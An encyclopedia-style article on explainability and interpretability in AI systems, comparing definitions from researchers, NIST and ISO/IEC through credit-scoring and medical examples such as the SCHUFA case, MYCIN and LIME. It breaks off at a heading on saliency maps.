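# Explainability and interpretability in AI systems

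## Two questions about one decision

People ask for explainability and interpretability when they cannot follow how an artificial intelligence (AI) system works. Explainability is the degree to which a user can retrace how the system reached a particular decision. Interpretability is the degree to which someone can describe the system's internals in simple terms that the reader understands. These are different properties, although many authors treat the two words as synonyms and some swap their definitions. Both have become pressing because lenders, hospitals and courts now rely on such systems for decisions about people.

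### A refused loan

A lender refused a loan to a German consumer, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that reports on consumers' creditworthiness. According to *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), SCHUFA's score is the probability that a person will, for instance, repay a loan. The calculation assumes that people will behave as others with comparable characteristics have behaved. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries that she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score, which was 85.96 according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, and outlined its method. It withheld the elements that went into the calculation and their weights, saying these were trade secrets.

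How did the system come to refuse this applicant? An answer would identify the entries in her file that lowered her score, or what would have had to be different for the lender to approve her. The score itself, 85.96, gives no reason. *Interpretable Selective Learning in Credit Risk* (2022) gives an example explanation written for a loan officer: the applicant's repayment last month was two months late, which makes the case similar to two others in the data.

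A second question is what the parts inside the system stand for. Suppose a lender scores applicants with a neural network, a model built from a very large number of small calculations. An analyst could submit altered copies of a rejected application, find that the network approves the copy with one fewer late payment, and tell the applicant so. That may be a good answer for the applicant, even though the analyst never looked inside the network. Now suppose a researcher does look inside, and finds one internal pattern that appears whenever a file shows recent late payments and another that appears when a credit history is short. She has learned something about the network's parts, but she can't tell this applicant why the lender refused her until she runs the applicant's file through the network and measures how much each pattern changed the score.

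Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) make the same distinction for neural networks in their survey of the field, *Explaining Explanations*. An account of a network's processing answers the question "Why does this particular input lead to that particular output?" They compare it to a program's execution trace, the record of the steps the program took on one run. An account of the network's representation answers "What information does the network contain?", and they compare it to a description of a program's internal data structures.

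### What a trained model consists of

A model is a calculation that turns facts about a case into an output, such as a probability of repayment. The facts that go in are its input variables: an income, a count of late payments or, for a photograph, the brightness of each pixel. The calculation also contains numbers that stay the same from case to case, called parameters, which set how much each input variable counts. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, write the simplest kind, a linear model, as

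$$y = a_0 + k_1x_1 + k_2x_2 + \dots + k_nx_n$$

where the *x*'s are the input variables, the *k*'s are parameters and *a*₀ is a baseline. With invented numbers, a lender's score might be 50, plus 4 for every year in the present job, minus 12 for every late payment in the past year, with a pass mark of 60. An applicant with three years in her job and one late payment scores 50 and fails. Without the late payment she would have scored 62. In a model this small the parameter −12 serves both questions at once: it tells her what the late payment cost her, and it is a part of the model whose meaning anyone can state.

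In machine learning, a training program sets the parameters using training data, which for a lender would be records of old loans and whether each borrower repaid. For a neural network, the program usually starts with arbitrary parameters. It then calculates predictions for the old cases, compares them with what happened, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats these steps many times. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and every new applicant's file goes through the same calculation.

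A neural network consists of small calculations, called units, arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own parameters, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sum (a common one turns negative sums into zero). The result is the unit's activation for that input. The first layer works on the input variables, each later layer works on the activations of earlier ones, and the last layer produces the output. Activations therefore differ from applicant to applicant, while the parameters stay the same.

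A language model is a neural network that takes in text and calculates how likely each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary is to come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it has a whole answer. The model is trained largely on text. A bank could give such a model a loan application in prose and ask for a recommendation. The words of the application would then be the input variables.

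Each of these steps is easy, but their number makes the whole computation hard to follow. According to Gilpin and colleagues, ResNet, an older image classifier, has about 50 million parameters and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify a single picture. A person doing one operation a second, without sleep, would need more than 300 years to retrace one classification.

A trained network also has no written rules that somebody could look up. If a programmer at a bank writes an instruction to refuse anyone with more than three late payments, a colleague can open the program and find that line. Training produces only parameters, so a network may behave almost exactly as if it followed the programmer's rule without any line containing it. Warwick Business School's *How can you trust AI* describes a network's abilities in the same way, as spread across vast stretches of the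 network rather than contained in a neat module that a human could read.

Labelling a network's units one by one explains the network less well than one might hope. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), summarising earlier research, notes that one unit can respond to several unrelated patterns, and that a network may represent more things than it has units by using directions, meaning particular mixtures of activation across many units. A pattern of activations that stands for something is called a feature, though the literature on credit often uses that word for input variables as well. The count of late payments in OQ's file is an input variable. If a network produced a characteristic pattern of activations for borrowers in financial trouble, that pattern would be a feature in the first sense, even though nobody had entered it as data.

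What the activations hold can matter even when the decisions look fine. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes an experiment on language models in high-stakes decisions. The experimenters first take the average difference, μ, between a layer's activations for different demographic groups. They then add it to the activations *h* for a single prompt:

$$\tilde{h} = h + d \cdot \alpha \cdot \mu$$

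Here *d* (+1 or −1) sets the direction of the push, and α (from 0 to 40) sets its strength. The experiment measures how often the decision flips. If μ is only noise, pushing along it should have no systematic effect. If pushes in opposite directions flip decisions at clearly different rates, the model has a directional bias that its ordinary, even-handed outputs do not show. An auditor who retraced ordinary decisions one at a time could miss this bias.

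### One decision or the whole model

An explanation of a single decision is local, and an explanation of how a model behaves in general is global. Credit scoring has needed both for some time. In 2018 the American credit-scoring company FICO (Fair Isaac Corporation) released anonymised data on home-equity loans and invited researchers to explain the risk of default. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) reports that FICO asked for explanations of both the whole model and individual predictions.

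The distinction between local and global accounts does not correspond to the one between explainability and interpretability. Explainability as defined above needs a local account because it is about a particular decision, while interpretability can be local or global. For example, a list of the features active in a network while it processes one applicant's file is local, and it describes the network's internals. A ranking of the input variables that matter most across all applicants is global, but an analyst can produce it without examining the model's internals.

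Accounts also differ in how they are produced. A post hoc method produces an account of a finished model, often by building a second, simpler model that imitates the first. The alternative is to build the model so that people can read it from the start. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) describes one such design from the FICO challenge, a "two-layer additive risk model" that sorts the input variables into meaningful groups, calculates a subscore for each group and combines the subscores into a final risk. A lender can read the whole model and can also find the factors that contributed most to a particular denial. The same work adds optional summaries for individual applicants. A summary might report that the model predicted default for all 594 other past applicants whose average months in file fell below 48. *An Interpretable Loan Credit Evaluation Method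 Based on Rule Representation Learner* (2023) describes another readable model, which converts into sets of rules so that a rejected applicant can see which rules her application met.

Researchers disagree about whether readable models are less accurate. Mumuni and Mumuni describe a general trend in which accuracy rises as readability falls, with rule sets and linear models at one end and deep neural networks at the other. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says it is a myth that this trade-off is necessary. Her evidence includes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1%. The two positions are closer than they sound. Rudin's claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful input variables, which describes most loan applications,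 and Mumuni and Mumuni accept that simple models compete well on simpler problems. The case for complex networks is much stronger for photographs and free text, although Rudin holds that some readability is possible there too. A lender who claims that only an unreadable model is accurate enough should therefore have to provide evidence for it.

Readable models also have limits. The parameters of a linear model show what each input variable contributes only if the variables are more or less independent. Mumuni and Mumuni warn that when two variables are correlated, as income and years in work may be, the parameters no longer adequately show what either one contributes.

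### Secrecy and complexity

A black box is a model whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot follow. Rudin writes that a model can be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because it is proprietary. SCHUFA's formula was a black box to OQ because it was proprietary, so even a formula short enough to fit on a page would not have helped her.

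A company can keep its model secret even when a simple model would solve the same problem. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again after release. It uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin reports that a model of three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts equally well. She sees no obvious way to build a business on selling the three rules. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* raises a similar suspicion about credit, that a company might prefer a "secret sauce" and have little incentive to offer more than modest local explanations.

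A court can order a company to disclose a formula, but the formula may be too complex to explain a decision, as a dispute in Austria brought out. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The firm pleaded trade secrecy. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the information it did give her showed that she had very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay. The Court held that she had a right to an explanation, but that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would count as one, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Gilpin and colleagues had made a similar point about neural networks seven years earlier. They write that publishing every parameter and operation of a network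 always gives a complete account, but that the most accurate accounts are not easy for people to interpret.

### Who asks, and why the training data matters to them

The person affected wants to know whether the decision rests on a mistake, and what she could contest or change. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) notes that American credit law requires a lender who refuses credit to give clear reasons or tell the applicant that she may request them. The loan officer, who operates the system, is responsible for the decision and prefers local accounts because they help in checking whether a given refusal is justified. Developers need to know why a model fails so that they can repair it, which often requires examining its internals. An auditor or regulator cares less about one applicant than about the pattern across thousands, including groups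 that the model may treat worse.

All of them depend on the training data, because a model can only reproduce patterns in its data. Mumuni and Mumuni point to models that learn spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold in the records by accident and fail elsewhere. Lending data are also inherently incomplete, because a lender learns whether a borrower repaid only if it made the loan. A model therefore has no outcomes for the people the lender refused, and cannot learn from them that the refusals were wrong.

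Faults in the training data are different from faults in the applicant's own data. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019), which uses FICO's loan data, shows an explanation in which the only problem with an application is a missing credit-bureau record. The applicant can try to get that corrected, but she can do nothing about faults in the old loan data the model learned from, and she will probably never see it. *Model-Agnostic Explanations using Minimal Forcing Subsets* (2020) examines a case of the second kind in the same FICO data, in which the model wrongly predicted that a borrower with good credit performance was a bad risk. The method identifies the training examples that supported the wrong prediction, so that the developer can check them for faults.

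## What the two words have been used to mean

The definition of interpretability above, as a simple description of a system's internals, comes from Gilpin and colleagues, computer scientists who were surveying ways to explain neural networks. The definition of explainability, as the ability to retrace a decision, comes from medical researchers in Austria who wanted doctors to be able to follow how a machine had reached its conclusion. Neither definition is standard. Some researchers use one word for both ideas, others distinguish the two words differently, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "explainability" for the mechanism inside the system.

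### Completeness and causability

Gilpin and colleagues call a system interpretable if people can understand its internals from a description that is simple enough to follow and uses vocabulary meaningful to them. Interpretability therefore depends on the reader's knowledge and biases as well as on the system. For example, "Unit 412 has an activation of 3.7" describes the inside of a lender's neural network, but a loan officer would learn nothing from it. "This unit responds to recent late payments" describes the same unit in terms she understands. The survey isn't entirely consistent in its definition, since its introduction loosely defines interpretability as "the science of comprehending what a model did (or might have done)", which concerns behaviour more than internals.

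Gilpin and colleagues think that interpretability is not enough for people to trust a black box. An explanation should also be complete, meaning that it describes the system's operation accurately. It is more complete when it lets someone anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. The invented lender above, for example, deducts 12 points for each late payment. An applicant who hears only that late payments count against her can predict that fewer would help, but not whether one fewer would get her the loan. If the lender also tells her the 12-point deduction, her score and the pass mark, she can work that out. With the whole formula, she can predict the decision for any applicant.

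They reserve the word "explainable" for models that are both interpretable and complete. Such a model can summarise the reasons for its behaviour, and people can question and audit it, which is more than being able to retrace a decision. They also suggest that someone has a satisfactory answer to a "why" question when she can no longer keep asking why. A person may have a "why should" question too. OQ, the German consumer whom the lender refused, could ask which entries lowered her score and why such entries should count against anyone, but retracing the decision answers only the first question.

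The demand for retracing comes from *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* (Holzinger, Langs and colleagues, 2019), which argues that even if AI systems come to play a huge part in medical decisions, human experts must still be able, on demand, to understand and retrace how the machine decided. Some early AI programs offered this as a by-product of the way they worked. MYCIN, which identified the bacteria behind severe infections and recommended antibiotics, reasoned by logical steps over symbols that people could read, so it could supply a trace of those steps. A neural network also leaves a trace, but it consists of activations rather than symbols that people can read.

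Their formal definition of explainability is more technical than the demand that led to it. They treat explainability as a property of a system. It highlights the parts of a model that contributed to a specific prediction or to the model's accuracy on its training data, and does not refer to what any person understands. For that they coined "causability", by analogy with usability. Causability is a property of a person, and means how well an explanation gives a human expert the understanding of causes that a task requires. They judge it by effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction.

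Suppose a program labels a tissue slide as cancerous and highlights the region that determined the label. If the highlighting is correct, the program does well on explainability. Causability is still low if a pathologist who looks at the region can't tell whether the shape of the cells mattered or only the colour of the stain. Causability is hard to measure because a doctor's own explanation relies on a causal model of the disease, and most machine-learning models contain no causal model. Holzinger and colleagues say that somebody would have to supply a causal model or work out a mapping between the doctor's model and the machine's. Defining explainability as the degree to which a *user* can retrace a decision combines parts of both concepts, because it requires a trace that the user can follow.

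### One word, or two words divided differently

Much of the earlier literature used one word for both ideas. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, counted more than 20,000 publications related to interpretability in five years and found little consensus on what it was. Starting from a dictionary, they defined it as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human", but added that explanation itself still had no formal definition. They then divided interpretability into global and local, and their example of the local kind is knowing why a lender rejected a particular loan application. In their terms, OQ's question to SCHUFA was a request for local interpretability, though it is clearly a case of explainability as defined above.

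Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review of social science research on explanation, also treats the two words as equivalent. Both mean the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. An explanation is one way to gain that understanding, and studying the model directly is another.

Zachary Lipton argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that people were using "interpretability" for several unrelated properties. He separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc explanation, which covers other useful information that people can get from a trained model. He described three levels of transparency, in which a person can carry out the model's whole calculation, say what each part means, or only understand the procedure that trained it. Post hoc explanations, which include written reasons, pictures and comparisons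 with similar cases, can help a user without revealing how the model works.

Montavon, Samek and Müller drew a distinction much closer to the one between reading internals and retracing decisions. As Holzinger and colleagues report it, an interpretation maps an abstract concept into a domain that a human expert can perceive and understand, and an explanation is the collection of elements in that domain that contributed to a decision about a given example. For a network that sorts photographs of animals, a picture of whatever its "dog" output responds to most strongly would be an interpretation, and the pixels that led it to label a particular photograph "dog" would be an explanation. The mapping is necessary because people cannot directly understand a network's internal representations. Holzinger and colleagues count images, text and graphics in up to three dimensions as directly understandable,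 but not the much higher-dimensional spaces in which networks represent words.

Rudin, who argues that lenders and courts should use readable models, applies the words to two kinds of model. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) quotes both of her definitions. An interpretable model is one whose form has been constrained by its designers so that it is useful to someone or fits what experts know about the subject. A lender could require, for example, that an extra late payment never raise a score. An explainable model is a black box that somebody explains afterwards by building a second model. When a lender reads the reason for a refusal from a short list of rules, Rudin would attribute this to the model's interpretability, even though the lender has retraced only a single decision.

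Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, reviewed 58 papers, most of them surveys, and found no agreement on the meaning of either word. They quote an influential pair of definitions from Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. The first defines interpretability as the ability to explain, or to give the meaning, in terms that a human understands. The second associates explainability with an interface between people and a decision-maker that is both comprehensible and an accurate proxy for the decision-maker, which resembles the demand by Gilpin and colleagues for accounts that are interpretable and complete. Because the definition of interpretability contains the verb "to explain", it is hard to see how it could distinguish the two properties.

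Saeed and Omlin then propose a distinction, which they admit is not ideal. Explainability provides insights to a particular audience to meet a need, and interpretability is the degree to which those insights make sense given what that audience already knows. Interpretability in this sense depends on both the insights and the audience. A list of points per type of credit account could be interpretable to a credit analyst but not to OQ, even though the model and the list are the same.

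### NIST's reversal

The sharpest conflict is with NIST, which published Broniatowski's report. He argues from experimental psychology that people form two kinds of mental representation of the same information at once. One is detailed and nearly verbatim, and the other is a "gist", which is simple and keeps the distinctions that matter for a decision. A weather model may calculate a precise probability of rain for each hour, which someone planning a day at the beach reduces to "essentially no chance of rain". A meteorologist looking at the model's equations may recognise signs of an approaching cold front and stay at home.

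For Broniatowski, an interpretation conveys the gist of an output, which is what the output means to a person given the system's purpose and that person's goals and values. An explanation describes the mechanism that produced the output, usually in technical detail and often to help someone improve the algorithm. His example is a car whose "check engine" light has come on. The explanation might be that the car's programming detected irregular fuel flow. The interpretation for the driver is that she should take the car to a mechanic.

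NIST adopted these meanings in its AI Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary guidelines for organisations that build or use AI. An excerpt from the framework, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as "the meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes". NIST distinguishes both from transparency, which can answer what happened in the system. Explainability can answer how the system made a decision, and interpretability can answer why it made the decision and what that means to the user.

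NIST's usage partly reverses that of Gilpin and colleagues. They used "interpretability" for descriptions of a system's internals that are simple and meaningful to the reader. NIST uses "explainability" for the description of internals and keeps simplicity and meaning under "interpretability", which no longer has to be about the internals.

The check-engine light also shows that the two vocabularies sometimes agree. "The program detected irregular fuel flow" retraces how the program reached one particular output, so it counts as explainability in both. A description of what each signal inside the car's diagnostic program stands for would be interpretability as defined above, but explainability for NIST. The advice to see a mechanic is interpretation for NIST, but it falls outside the distinction between retracing decisions and reading internals because it concerns what to do about the output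 rather than where the output came from.

Broniatowski's notion of purpose also includes standards of evaluation. He describes a classifier that sorts job applicants by comparing them with reference candidates from its training data. The explanation for "not eligible" is that the algorithm selected certain profiles as minimally acceptable and that this applicant's qualifications were worse overall. An interpretation justifies the sorting by its purpose, which is to select on merit, and a classifier that sorted by age or race would fail that purpose. An applicant could have a perfect explanation of her rejection without learning whether it was justified in this sense. That question resembles the "why should" question that Gilpin and colleagues mention.

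NIST's practical advice does not keep to its own distinction, however. It recommends managing a lack of explainability by describing how AI systems function, and addressing risks to interpretability by communicating why the system made a particular prediction or recommendation. Most authors who separate the words would call the latter an explanation, since it describes how a decision was reached without referring to purpose. Distinguishing "how" from "why" does not help much either, since "Her score fell because of two late payments" could answer both questions.

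The difference could matter in a contract. Suppose a bank requires a supplier's credit model to be "interpretable". The supplier could meet NIST's definition by giving clear guidance on what a score of 85 means for a lending decision, but Rudin's definition would require a model that people can read. Both parties could sign in good faith and discover the disagreement only after a regulator asked to see inside the model. NIST's wording may change, since NIST reported on its website in July 2026 that a new version of the framework was in progress.

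### Three definitions from ISO and IEC

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which develop joint standards on information technology, have defined explainability three times in five years. *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (ISO/IEC, 2020), a technical report for software testers, defines explainability as the "level of understanding how the AI-based system came up with a given result" and interpretability as the "level of understanding how the underlying (AI) technology works". This pair comes closest to the division between understanding one decision and understanding the system's internals. The definition of interpretability is looser, though, because a tester could understand how neural networks work in general without knowing what any part of the network she is testing represents.

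ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), the standard for AI terminology, defines explainability as the property of an AI system to express the important factors influencing its results in a way that humans can understand. ITI (2022), a trade association of technology companies, adopted this definition. It adds that the purpose is to say why the system made its decision, without arguing that the decision was the best one. ITI notes that people often use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, and it kept "explainability" so that its members' terms would match the standard's.

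The newest definition is in ISO/IEC's technical specification *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (September 2025). Its introduction refers to "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and adopts explainability as an umbrella term, so that organisations can use the guidance whichever word a regulation contains. The specification defines explainability as the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". While the 2022 definition required the system to express factors in an understandable way, this one depends on what a given audience can comprehend, so a page of factors might be enough for an auditor but not for an applicant.

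A March 2025 draft of the specification defines the terms in more detail, although ISO/IEC warns that drafts can change. It defines an explanation as the result of expressing reasons in a way that humans can understand, and an interpretation as the result of a human understanding them. Either can concern a single decision or the whole system, so scope does not distinguish them. The draft reserves "intrinsic interpretability" for models whose structure or content represents their decision process in an intelligible way. Under this definition, access to the model is not enough, and a structure of millions of parameters does not usually qualify.

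The draft also allows an explanation to express either a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the decision, or a justification, which is information sufficient to reach the decision, whether or not the system relied on it. If a lender's model refused an applicant because of her postcode, and her file also contained enough missed payments to warrant a refusal, the postcode would be the rationale and the missed payments a justification. Citing either would count as an "explanation" under the draft, although only the postcode led to the refusal.

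### Acts of a person

In *GFGE* (General Framework for Generating Explanations), Zhong (2026) distinguishes the two words much as the ISO/IEC draft does and builds a theory on that distinction. Zhong defines interpretability as how far a person can make sense of an event, a model or another person's account, and explainability as the capacity to construct and communicate an account meant to make an event or outcome understandable. The definitions describe roles in an exchange between people, and Zhong does not intend them to sort AI systems into two classes.

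In a credit case, for example, an analyst at the bank examines the applicant's data, the model and its output, and works out what they mean, which Zhong calls sense-reading. She then selects part of what she has found and presents it to the applicant, which is sense-giving. The applicant interprets that account using her own background knowledge, and may take from it something the analyst did not intend. Both people interpret, and the account that passes between them is the explanation. On this view, software that ranks the input variables neither interprets nor explains, because it only extracts candidate evidence for a person to interpret.

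Zhong's definitions make it easy to see whether a failure occurred because the analyst misread the model or because the applicant misread the analyst. They are less helpful for comparing two models, since Zhong offers them as working definitions that depend on the observer, not as scales of measurement. The paper tests how well the framework can describe existing methods, but not whether anyone understands the resulting explanations better.

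Put as questions, the definitions compare as follows.

| Source | Question behind "explainability" or "explanation" | Question behind "interpretability" or "interpretation" |
|---|---|---|
| Gilpin and colleagues | Why does the system behave as it does, in an account that is both understandable and complete? | What is inside the system, in simple words that mean something to the reader? |
| Holzinger and colleagues | Which parts of the model contributed to this prediction, or to its accuracy in training? | No separate question; "causability" concerns how well a person understands the causes |
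| Doshi-Velez and Kim | No separate question | What is the system doing, in general or in this case, in terms a human understands? |
| Miller | Same as for interpretability | How well can an observer understand the cause of a decision? |
| Lipton | What else can people learn from the finished model? (post hoc explanation) | An umbrella for post hoc explanation and for transparency: how does the model work? |
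| Montavon, Samek and Müller | Which elements of this example led to this decision? | What does an abstract concept look like in terms a person can perceive? |
| Rudin | What does a second model tell people about this black box? | Can people read the model itself? |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | What account of the decision-maker is both accurate and comprehensible? | What does it mean, in terms a human understands? |
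| Saeed and Omlin | What does this audience need to know? | Does the account make sense, given what the audience knows? |
| Broniatowski and NIST | How did the mechanism produce the output? | What does the output mean for its purpose and its user? |
| ISO/IEC, testing guidelines (2020) | How did the system come up with this result? | How does the underlying technology work? |
| ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), as adopted by ITI | Which important factors influenced the result? | Often the same question, according to ITI |
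| ISO/IEC, specification (2025) | What are the reasons for the system's behaviour, for a given audience? | Part of explainability; in the March 2025 draft, what has a person understood? |
| Zhong | What account would make this outcome understandable to someone else? | What can an observer understand from what is in front of her? |

### What people in the field say

Published definitions don't determine how people use the words at work. Between December 2023 and September 2024, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work on software that handles human language, ten from industry and five from universities. Seven of the 15 agreed that the two words are interchangeable (*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, 2025).

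In their other answers, participants agreed more than that figure suggests. Ten said explainability refers to a model's output and decisions, in one person's words "regardless of the model's inner workings and process". Ten also said interpretability refers to understanding the model itself, including its internals, whatever the specific output. Only eight had rejected the idea that the words are interchangeable, so at least two who accepted it still connected explainability with outputs. The majority usage is close to that of the ISO/IEC testing guidelines and conflicts with NIST's.

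The sample is small, and Dhaini and colleagues warn against generalising from their percentages. They contacted 94 experts to get these 15 interviews. They also sent the questions in advance and asked participants to define and differentiate the two terms, which may have prompted some to draw a distinction they rarely make in practice. Industry participants used simpler and more consistent terms than academics did. Most participants wanted common definitions, and one said that these matter when a product can affect people's lives. The paper itself uses "explainability" for both ideas to keep the presentation simple.

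### The objection that the concepts do no work

The number of competing definitions could be a reason to give up on the words, and the philosopher Maya Krishnan makes a version of this argument in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She holds that interpretability and related terms have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people want interpretability as a means to something else, such as preventing discrimination or knowing whether they are justified in believing an output. Once they state that aim directly, they often find other ways to reach it. For example, a bank can check whether a model's predictions are reliable by comparing them with what borrowers later did, and it can look for discrimination by comparing results across groups. If she is right, insisting on interpretability may narrow the search for solutions too early.

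The table above is good evidence for her first claim. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept part of the second. They agree that systems for sorting mail by postal code need no explanation, because engineers have studied the problem well and validated the systems in real use. But they think some aims are hard to state as directly as Krishnan's argument requires. Nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and a lender's idea of fairness may be too abstract to write into a test. They call this incompleteness in the formulation of the problem, which is different from the incompleteness of an explanation, and they regard explanations as one way to make the gaps visible.

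Researchers can give these vague concepts a definite meaning by choosing a task for people to perform. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest giving people an explanation of a model and a new input, then asking them to predict the model's output or to say what would have to change for the output to be different. Neither task requires agreement on what "interpretability" means.

The question about a single decision also remains if we drop the word. OQ believed that some of the entries in her file were wrong. Even if a study of a million borrowers showed that SCHUFA's scores are reliable on average, she would not know whether she was refused the loan because of a false entry. Krishnan could answer that OQ needs a correction, not an explanation, and that the lender could delete the disputed entries and recalculate the score. That would be a good remedy, but it would also retrace the decision, because comparing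 the two scores would show what the entries had contributed.

The objection is stronger against reading a model's internals. Few people want to know what a network's parts represent out of curiosity alone. Developers examine them to find faults, and would have little reason to do so if ordinary testing found the same faults with less effort. The case for interpretability therefore depends on evidence that reading a model's internals reveals faults that testing its outputs misses.

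## Retracing a decision

Retracing a decision means starting from one output of a system and working back to what produced it. People who ask for this may want different things. OQ could have asked SCHUFA for the steps its program took to reach 85.96, or for the weight it gave each entry in her file. She could have asked what would have had to be different for the lender to approve the loan. Or she might have been content with a reason in words, like one a loan officer would give. A method that provides one of these four answers may not help with the others.

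### The rules behind a diagnosis

The steps are easiest to supply when people wrote them. MYCIN, the early medical program that could trace its own reasoning, used rules its developers had collected from experts. Under one rule, being round and gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain) was strongly suggestive evidence, 0.8 on MYCIN's scale, that an organism was *Neisseria*. The program worked backwards from a goal, such as the organism's identity, to the rules that could determine it and the facts those rules required. When it could not infer a fact, it prompted the doctor for it.

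The doctor could also question the program. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, lists three facts it has established, and prints the rule it is trying to apply. A second WHY brings up the rule one level higher, which uses the category to find the organism's identity. HOW moves down the chain of reasoning to show how MYCIN established a fact. When asked about one of the three facts, MYCIN cites Rule 27, and when asked about the stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

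MYCIN could explain its decisions because it recorded every goal it had pursued, every rule it had tried and why any rule had failed, in what Scott and colleagues call a history tree. Its developers had also built all the rules from only 60 basic elements, each with a template for turning it into English. A doctor could also ask why MYCIN had not reached some other conclusion, and it would list the conditions that had blocked the relevant rules.

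This trace is accurate, since the rules that MYCIN prints are the ones it executed, but it may not explain enough. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes an attempt to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, which showed how little the printed rules explained. One rule is not to prescribe tetracycline to a child under eight. The reason is that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN contained nothing about bones or teeth. The order of its questions depended on the order in which it tried the rules for a goal, which was numerical and reflected when people had entered them. If a student asked why MYCIN considered alcoholism before steroids, a true answer would be that the alcoholism rule has a lower number, which is of no medical use.

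*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) gives another example in its history of the field. Under one MYCIN rule, a patient's infection may be fungal if the patient lives in California's San Joaquin Valley. Nothing in the program explains the link between the valley and the fungus. The developers did not at first consider such gaps a defect, because printing a readable trace was already a substantial advance and they expected doctors to know the background. By 1988, Moore and Swartout were attacking the idea that a recap of the program's steps is an explanation.

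The criticism is fair, but it concerns the "why should" question rather than the retracing. A doctor could check whether MYCIN had misread a laboratory result from the trace alone. People also often fail to meet the standard the criticism sets. When Clancey asked doctors to justify rules they believed and followed, they often could not, or gave slow and tentative reasons.

A neural network has no such rules to print, and its computation has far too many steps for a person to read. Researchers who want to retrace a decision therefore usually estimate how much each part of the input mattered.

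### A simple model around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a widely known method of this kind. LIME works by submitting inputs to the model and reading the outputs, without access to its internals.

1. Describe the case as a set of parts that a person can recognise, each either present or absent. For a message these are its words, and for a photograph they are patches of similar pixels.
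2. Make many altered copies by removing parts at random.
3. Run every copy through the model and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how closely it resembles the original.
5. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one with a limited number of terms, to the copies and their outputs. Its parameters are the explanation.

In symbols, with *f* for the black box and *g* for the simple model, LIME looks for

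$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here *z* is an altered copy, *z′* is the list of parts that remain in it, and π is the copy's weight. The sum measures how badly the simple model imitates the black box near the original case *x*, and Ω penalises simple models that are too long to read.

An invented lender shows what comes out. Its model calculates the risk of default, in percent, as

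$$\text{risk} = 10 + 20D + 10S + 30DS$$

where *D* is 1 for an applicant with high debt and *S* is 1 for one with a short credit history, and otherwise each is 0. The lender refuses anyone above 40. An applicant with both problems has a risk of 70 and gets a refusal. The last term matters most here, because debt and a short history together add more than they would separately.

Suppose an analyst can query this model but can't read the formula. She needs only four versions of the application: the original (risk 70), one without the debt (20), one without the short history (30) and one with neither (10). If she gives the original a weight of 1, each copy with one change a weight of ½, and the copy with two changes ¼, the best linear fit has a parameter of 40 for debt and 30 for short history. It puts the applicant's risk at about 67 rather than 70, because a linear formula can't reproduce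 the extra 30 points for the combination. If she had weighted all four versions equally, the parameters would have been 35 and 25. The analyst chooses the weights, and an applicant who receives the result will not see them.

Ribeiro and colleagues describe two further limits. The parts chosen in step 1 may be unable to express the model's reason. For example, a list of image patches cannot show that a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone. The black box may also be so nonlinear near the case that no linear model fits. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the black box on the altered copies and reporting the result to the user.

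The results can still be easy to read. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a program that sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. For one message, the words that influenced the program's prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. Explaining one prediction took under three seconds on a laptop for a model made of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes for an image network.

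### Saliency maps

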